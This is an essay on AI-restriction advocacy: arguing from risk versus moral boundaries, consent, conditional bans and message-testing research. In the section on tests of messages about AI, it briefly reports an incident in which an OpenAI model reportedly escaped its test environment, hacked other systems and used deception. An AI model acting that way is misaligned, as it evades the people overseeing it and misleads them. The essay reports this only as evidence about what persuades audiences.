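Advocates of AI restrictions can argue that the technology is dangerous and should be restricted until someone shows it is safe, or that some ways of building or using it are wrong even if they are safe. The choice affects whom they persuade now and what happens to a restriction years later, when evidence has come in or nothing terrible has happened.

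### What the two sides say now

Most groups that want to stop the most advanced AI argue from risk. PauseAI, a network of volunteers, wants governments to pause the development of superhuman AI because of its dangers, including human extinction. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group argues that governance is more likely to succeed with a popular movement behind it, and that people worried about extinction have badly neglected building one.

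ControlAI, another campaign group, pays video creators to spread its warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, sees a "massive awareness gap with the public". He seems to assume that people would object if they knew the danger, and therefore need information more than a new moral principle.

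Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a ban also rests mostly on their prediction of disaster. The Future of Life Institute wants public consent as well as scientific agreement on safety. In the institute's survey (2025), just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven.

Religious leaders more often argue from moral boundaries. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Some supporters of a pause want a moral boundary for strategic reasons. They doubt that regulation alone can slow the race between companies, so they want people to regard the AI industry as shameful or even evil.

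Many critics want to base policy on measurable harms. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes the argument of venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who demands extraordinary proof for the extraordinary claim that AI could destroy humanity. He also sees a contradiction in imagining an AI clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough for a software bug or a badly written rule to derail it. The demand for proof is the stronger point, because a very capable system could still pursue the wrong goal without contradiction.

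Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI's effects on society, questioned in 2023 how much attention worries about existential risk deserve, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). She wants companies to be held accountable for the harm they cause now, so tying policy to measured harm doesn't always mean less regulation.

### The case for arguing from risk

The case has four premises:

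1. People can check a claim about risk.
2. Such a claim can persuade people with different moral views.
3. It allows a restriction to end when nobody needs it any more.
4. Experts and regulators know how to use it.

The dangers of existing models are the easiest to check. A regulator can test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, but not whether a future superintelligence would turn on people. So the premise that risks can be checked is true of some AI risks but doubtful for the one that worries PauseAI most.

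The strongest advantage of arguing from risk is probably that it can persuade people with different values. A Catholic and an atheist may disagree about whether a chatbot can offend human dignity, but neither wants someone to use one to make a virus.

A restriction based on risk can also end in stages. NIH exempted gene-splicing experiments one class at a time, which it could hardly have done if it had declared gene splicing wrong. But basing a restriction on risk doesn't guarantee that it will end this way. The current US ban on dangerous pathogen research, for example, includes no condition for lifting it, so advocates who value this advantage need to write such a condition into the restriction.

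Regulators can turn a claim about risk into a test, a threshold or a safety case. But experts then control much of the decision, and many of the experts on AI work for AI companies. Susan Wright made a similar complaint about Asilomar.

### False alarms and quiet years

When a warning about risk doesn't come true, people can use it to discredit later warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, such as mass-produced fake news. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

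How much credibility an advocate should lose after a period without a disaster depends on what the advocate predicted. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an advocate is right about the danger, and assumes there is no danger if the advocate is wrong. Five years then pass without a disaster.

| Predicted chance of disaster each year | Chance of five quiet years if the advocate is right | Listener's new confidence in the advocate |
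|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 44% |
| 20% | 33% | 25% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% |

An advocate who gave the 5 percent figure has hardly been refuted. But many listeners will remember only that somebody said AI would kill everyone and it didn't. Stating a probability and a time period protects an advocate's reputation, though a careful warning probably gets less attention than an alarming one.

When a restriction prevents harm, outsiders can't easily tell whether it worked or there was never any danger. So if advocates argue only from risk, opponents may cite the absence of harm as evidence that the restriction is unnecessary.

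### The case for a moral boundary, and what it costs

A moral boundary such as "no machine may decide to kill" is easy to remember, and people can recognize a violation without estimating a probability. It also doesn't weaken during periods without disasters, because people's support for it never depended on expecting one.

Moral conviction also helps people resist pressure. Luttrell and Togans cite experiments in which people who saw their view as moral gave in less to a group that disagreed with them. Other research links such convictions to protest and civic participation. A movement against some of the world's richest companies needs members who will continue despite setbacks.

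But advocates may put the moral boundary in the wrong place. If they persuade the public that AI companions are wrong in themselves, a resulting ban will cover a companion that helps an isolated old man as well as one that exploits a teenager. The campaign against Golden Rice shows how opposition to a whole technology can block one of its more useful products. If the boundary is a mistake, people may keep it despite evidence of lost benefits.

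Moral pressure may also lead people to hide their behavior instead of changing it. Decolonial Futures' *To the Advocates of AI Shutdown* argues that such pressure unites people who already agree, alienates those who are unsure, and makes users conceal their AI use for fear of public shaming. This fits the finding that people think less of coworkers who use AI.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, start from the observation that AI has not become a strongly polarizing political issue. Advocates could lose this advantage if one party adopted an AI boundary as a mark of loyalty, because the other might then reject even modest safety rules.

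Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello led the research on the moralization of AI. In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), she argues that it is hard to keep people who condemn AI in the conversation long enough to listen and be heard. She also warns that moral condemnation can slide toward accepting violence.

One reader pointed out that Oldemburgo de Mello's studies did not compare critics with companies, and that it may be harder to make companies put responsibility before profit. She answered that regulation would leave companies little choice, but that good regulation needs critics who help write it. Another reader objected that people moralize because nobody engages with them otherwise. When the Pope raised concerns about AI, this reader said, commentators turned the discussion to the dangers of government or the Vatican's wish for status.

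Michael Inzlicht, Oldemburgo de Mello's former supervisor, would like people to moralize as little as possible, and to stay open to evidence when they do. Oldemburgo de Mello doesn't ask critics to give up their moral views. She thinks critics have little power compared with AI companies, which can easily dismiss them if their facts are wrong. In her follow-up essay that August, she accepted that refusing to negotiate over AI could be reasonable, then asked whether it is, given what people know about the technology.

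Risk arguments can also lead to violence. Someone who believes that a laboratory is about to kill everybody has a motive to attack the people who work there, even if they don't think AI is wrong in itself. Advocates who use either kind of argument therefore need to reject violence explicitly.

### Experiments on moral and practical messages

The best direct evidence comes from *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (2022). In three experiments, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues tried to turn American adults against software for crime surveillance or for selecting job applicants.

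Everyone in the first two experiments read a neutral description of the software, then rated their support for it and how much their view reflected their core moral beliefs. About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to read either the same description again or a version with an added argument. The added argument was either moral (that the software was harmful, unfair or a threat to liberty) or practical (that it was expensive and inefficient). The third experiment took place in a single session.

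The table gives the difference from the neutral description in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Experiment | Argument | Increase in opposition | Change in moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime surveillance, 2,151 people | Harm | 0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Liberty | 0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Cost | 0.43 | −0.10 (could be chance) |
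| Hiring, 1,590 people | Harm and fairness | 0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Cost | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| Hiring, 1,015 people | Harm and fairness | 0.78 | +0.55 |
| | Cost | 0.67 | −0.20 |

Moral and practical arguments persuaded people about equally well, but readers' moral convictions were stronger after the moral arguments and weaker after the practical ones.

In the last experiment, Kodapanakkal and colleagues also measured willingness to compromise. Participants chose among six policies, from full use of the hiring software to none, and earned money only if an opponent chose the same policy. Those who had read the moral argument conceded 0.16 standard deviations less than those who had read the neutral text. They were also more inclined to support a politician who refused to compromise. The practical argument did not make people concede more, so advocates shouldn't expect it to make their audience more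 willing to compromise.

These results are easy to misapply to AI safety. The researchers counted harm as a moral argument, and their practical argument was about money. A warning that superintelligence could kill everyone would therefore count as a moral argument, although it is a claim about risk. The experiments did not compare arguments about danger with arguments for a boundary that applies even without danger.

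The experiments suggest that people can't avoid moralizing AI just by talking about its risks. Both practical and moral arguments made people think the software was riskier, but only the moral ones made them angrier and more disgusted. The tone of a warning may therefore matter as much as its subject. An engineer who explains how often a safeguard fails might lead listeners to moralize AI less than a campaigner who describes the victims would, though the researchers didn't test this.

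The effects on conviction and compromise were mostly small, and the researchers measured them right after people read the messages. Surveillance and hiring software were also less politically charged than abortion or immigration.

Another set of experiments suggests that advocates should suit their message to the audience. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports that moral appeals worked better than practical ones on people who already saw an issue in moral terms, and worse on people who didn't. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a convenient tool may therefore respond better to practical arguments than to moral ones.

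### Tests of messages about AI

Advocates have started to test messages about AI itself. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

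Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this may be because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover.

The messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, though they also concerned catastrophe. This suggests people respond better to a danger they can picture, even if it is a large one. The method only ranks messages against one another, so a message in last place might still persuade people. It also can't show whether anyone would actually sign a petition.

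In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the firm, an OpenAI model had escaped from its isolated test environment, hacked others and used deception.

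The incident was much more persuasive, and it horrified many people. Engagious says that people who had dismissed catastrophic risk as fearmongering now found it plausible. This is encouraging for advocates who argue from risk, because it shows people responding to evidence. But the firm gives no numbers, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so those changes may explain some of the effect.

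One of those other changes was closer to a moral boundary. In the first round, people were unimpressed by the claim that AI makes users dumber, because those who used it didn't think it had. The claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which nobody could easily refute, did much better.

A longer argument about extinction can also change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares that included a two-sided conversation. Among 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. Views shifted more among people who knew less about the subject. But the audience was already unusually worried before the talk, and nobody has shown that the change lasted.

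### Risk without consent

Advocates can also combine a moral principle with a claim about risk. The best-known combination is an argument from consent:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their consent.
2. Companies that build superintelligence expose everyone to such a risk.
3. Most people have not consented.

Advocates of AI restrictions can argue from both a moral boundary and risk. The moral premise is that companies should not impose serious risks on people without their consent, and huge profits or even medical benefits don't automatically override it. The empirical premise is that AI companies are imposing such a risk. Together, these premises imply that the companies should stop until people consent or the risk is no longer serious. Someone who holds the moral principle firmly could therefore still accept an end to the restriction if evidence showed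 that AI was safe.

It is hard to decide which risks are serious. Every driver exposes pedestrians to a small risk without asking them, yet hardly anyone wants to ban driving. Suppose a new AI model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction, a level that at least one participant in the debate over a pause has called acceptable. That is roughly an individual American's chance of dying in a road accident in a year, but across 8 billion people it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

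The comparison with driving also overlooks that road deaths happen separately and leave survivors who can improve the roads, while extinction would leave no one. Drivers and pedestrians live under traffic laws that their own governments can change, but people in most countries have no say over an AI company in California.

Consent is hard to obtain as well as to define. Requiring everyone to agree would let one person stop any project, while relying on a vote raises the question of whether Americans can consent on behalf of Kenyans. Opponents of restrictions can add that patients who might die waiting for an AI-designed cure didn't consent to the delay. Most people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to help them. That partly answers the objection, but it won't satisfy anyone who judges policies only by their results.

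Even so, the consent argument is better suited to a pluralist country than an appeal to revulsion, because opponents of the consent argument can dispute the size of the risk, the need for consent or the way to obtain it. It also explains why the public should have a say even if experts agree.

### A ban that says how it ends

Another way to combine the two arguments is a firm ban with a published condition for lifting it. This is nearly as simple as a moral boundary. It also survives years without a disaster better than an ordinary warning does, because developers bear the burden of proof and a clean record isn't enough to meet it.

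A conditional ban works only as well as its conditions are defined. The superintelligence statement, for example, doesn't name anyone to judge whether its conditions have been met. A more usable version would name the judge, describe the tests, set a date for review and allow the research that developers need to show that they have met the conditions. Otherwise, supporters of the ban can keep asking for more proof.

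How advocates win the ban could also affect whether they can end it. The experiments on surveillance and hiring software suggest that if advocates recruit supporters with vivid stories of harm, some will become more moralistic and less willing to compromise. These supporters may feel betrayed when a committee announces that developers have met the condition for lifting the ban. Advocates could reduce this danger by mentioning the condition whenever they ask for the ban.

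### Whether a tactical boundary is honest

An advocate who opposes superintelligence only because it is dangerous, but tells audiences it is wrong in itself, misleads them about what would change the advocate's mind. If the danger later disappeared, those audiences would be left defending a moral boundary the advocate never believed in. Opponents would also have good reason to distrust the advocate's claims about risk.

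People can honestly support a firm rule for practical reasons if they explain those reasons. A recovering alcoholic may refuse every drink without believing that a glass of wine is immoral. A diplomat might want an absolute ban on lethal autonomous weapons because inspectors couldn't enforce a more flexible rule.

Advocates who emphasize whichever concern is most popular are harder to judge. A February 2025 post, *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, distinguishes persuasion, which changes what people believe, from framing, which changes how much weight they give to beliefs they already have. Trippenbach and colleagues take catastrophic risk seriously but recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create public demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. Engagious likewise recommends starting with current worries and moving on to catastrophe.

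Appealing to concerns about jobs and children to win support for AI restrictions is honest if the advocates share those concerns and say openly which laws they want. But a father who signs a petition about chatbots and teenagers hasn't asked for a ban on superintelligence. He may also lose interest once companies protect children's accounts, so the tactic could fail even if nobody objects to it.

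### Whether advocates can create a taboo

One message can strengthen moral conviction slightly, but the effect falls far short of a taboo. Even a month of videos about animal suffering had little or no effect on most of the meat eaters in Feinberg's study. Smoking took decades to become a moral issue, while human cloning repelled most people without much of a campaign.

A moral taboo on AI would be harder to establish than one on cloning, because so many people already use and enjoy AI. A taboo on superintelligence may be easier to establish than one on chatbots, since nobody uses superintelligence yet. But people who moralize one use of AI tend to moralize others, so advocates may not be able to confine the taboo to superintelligence. For example, a campaign to stop superintelligence because it might kill everyone could also turn patients against AI that reads their X-rays.
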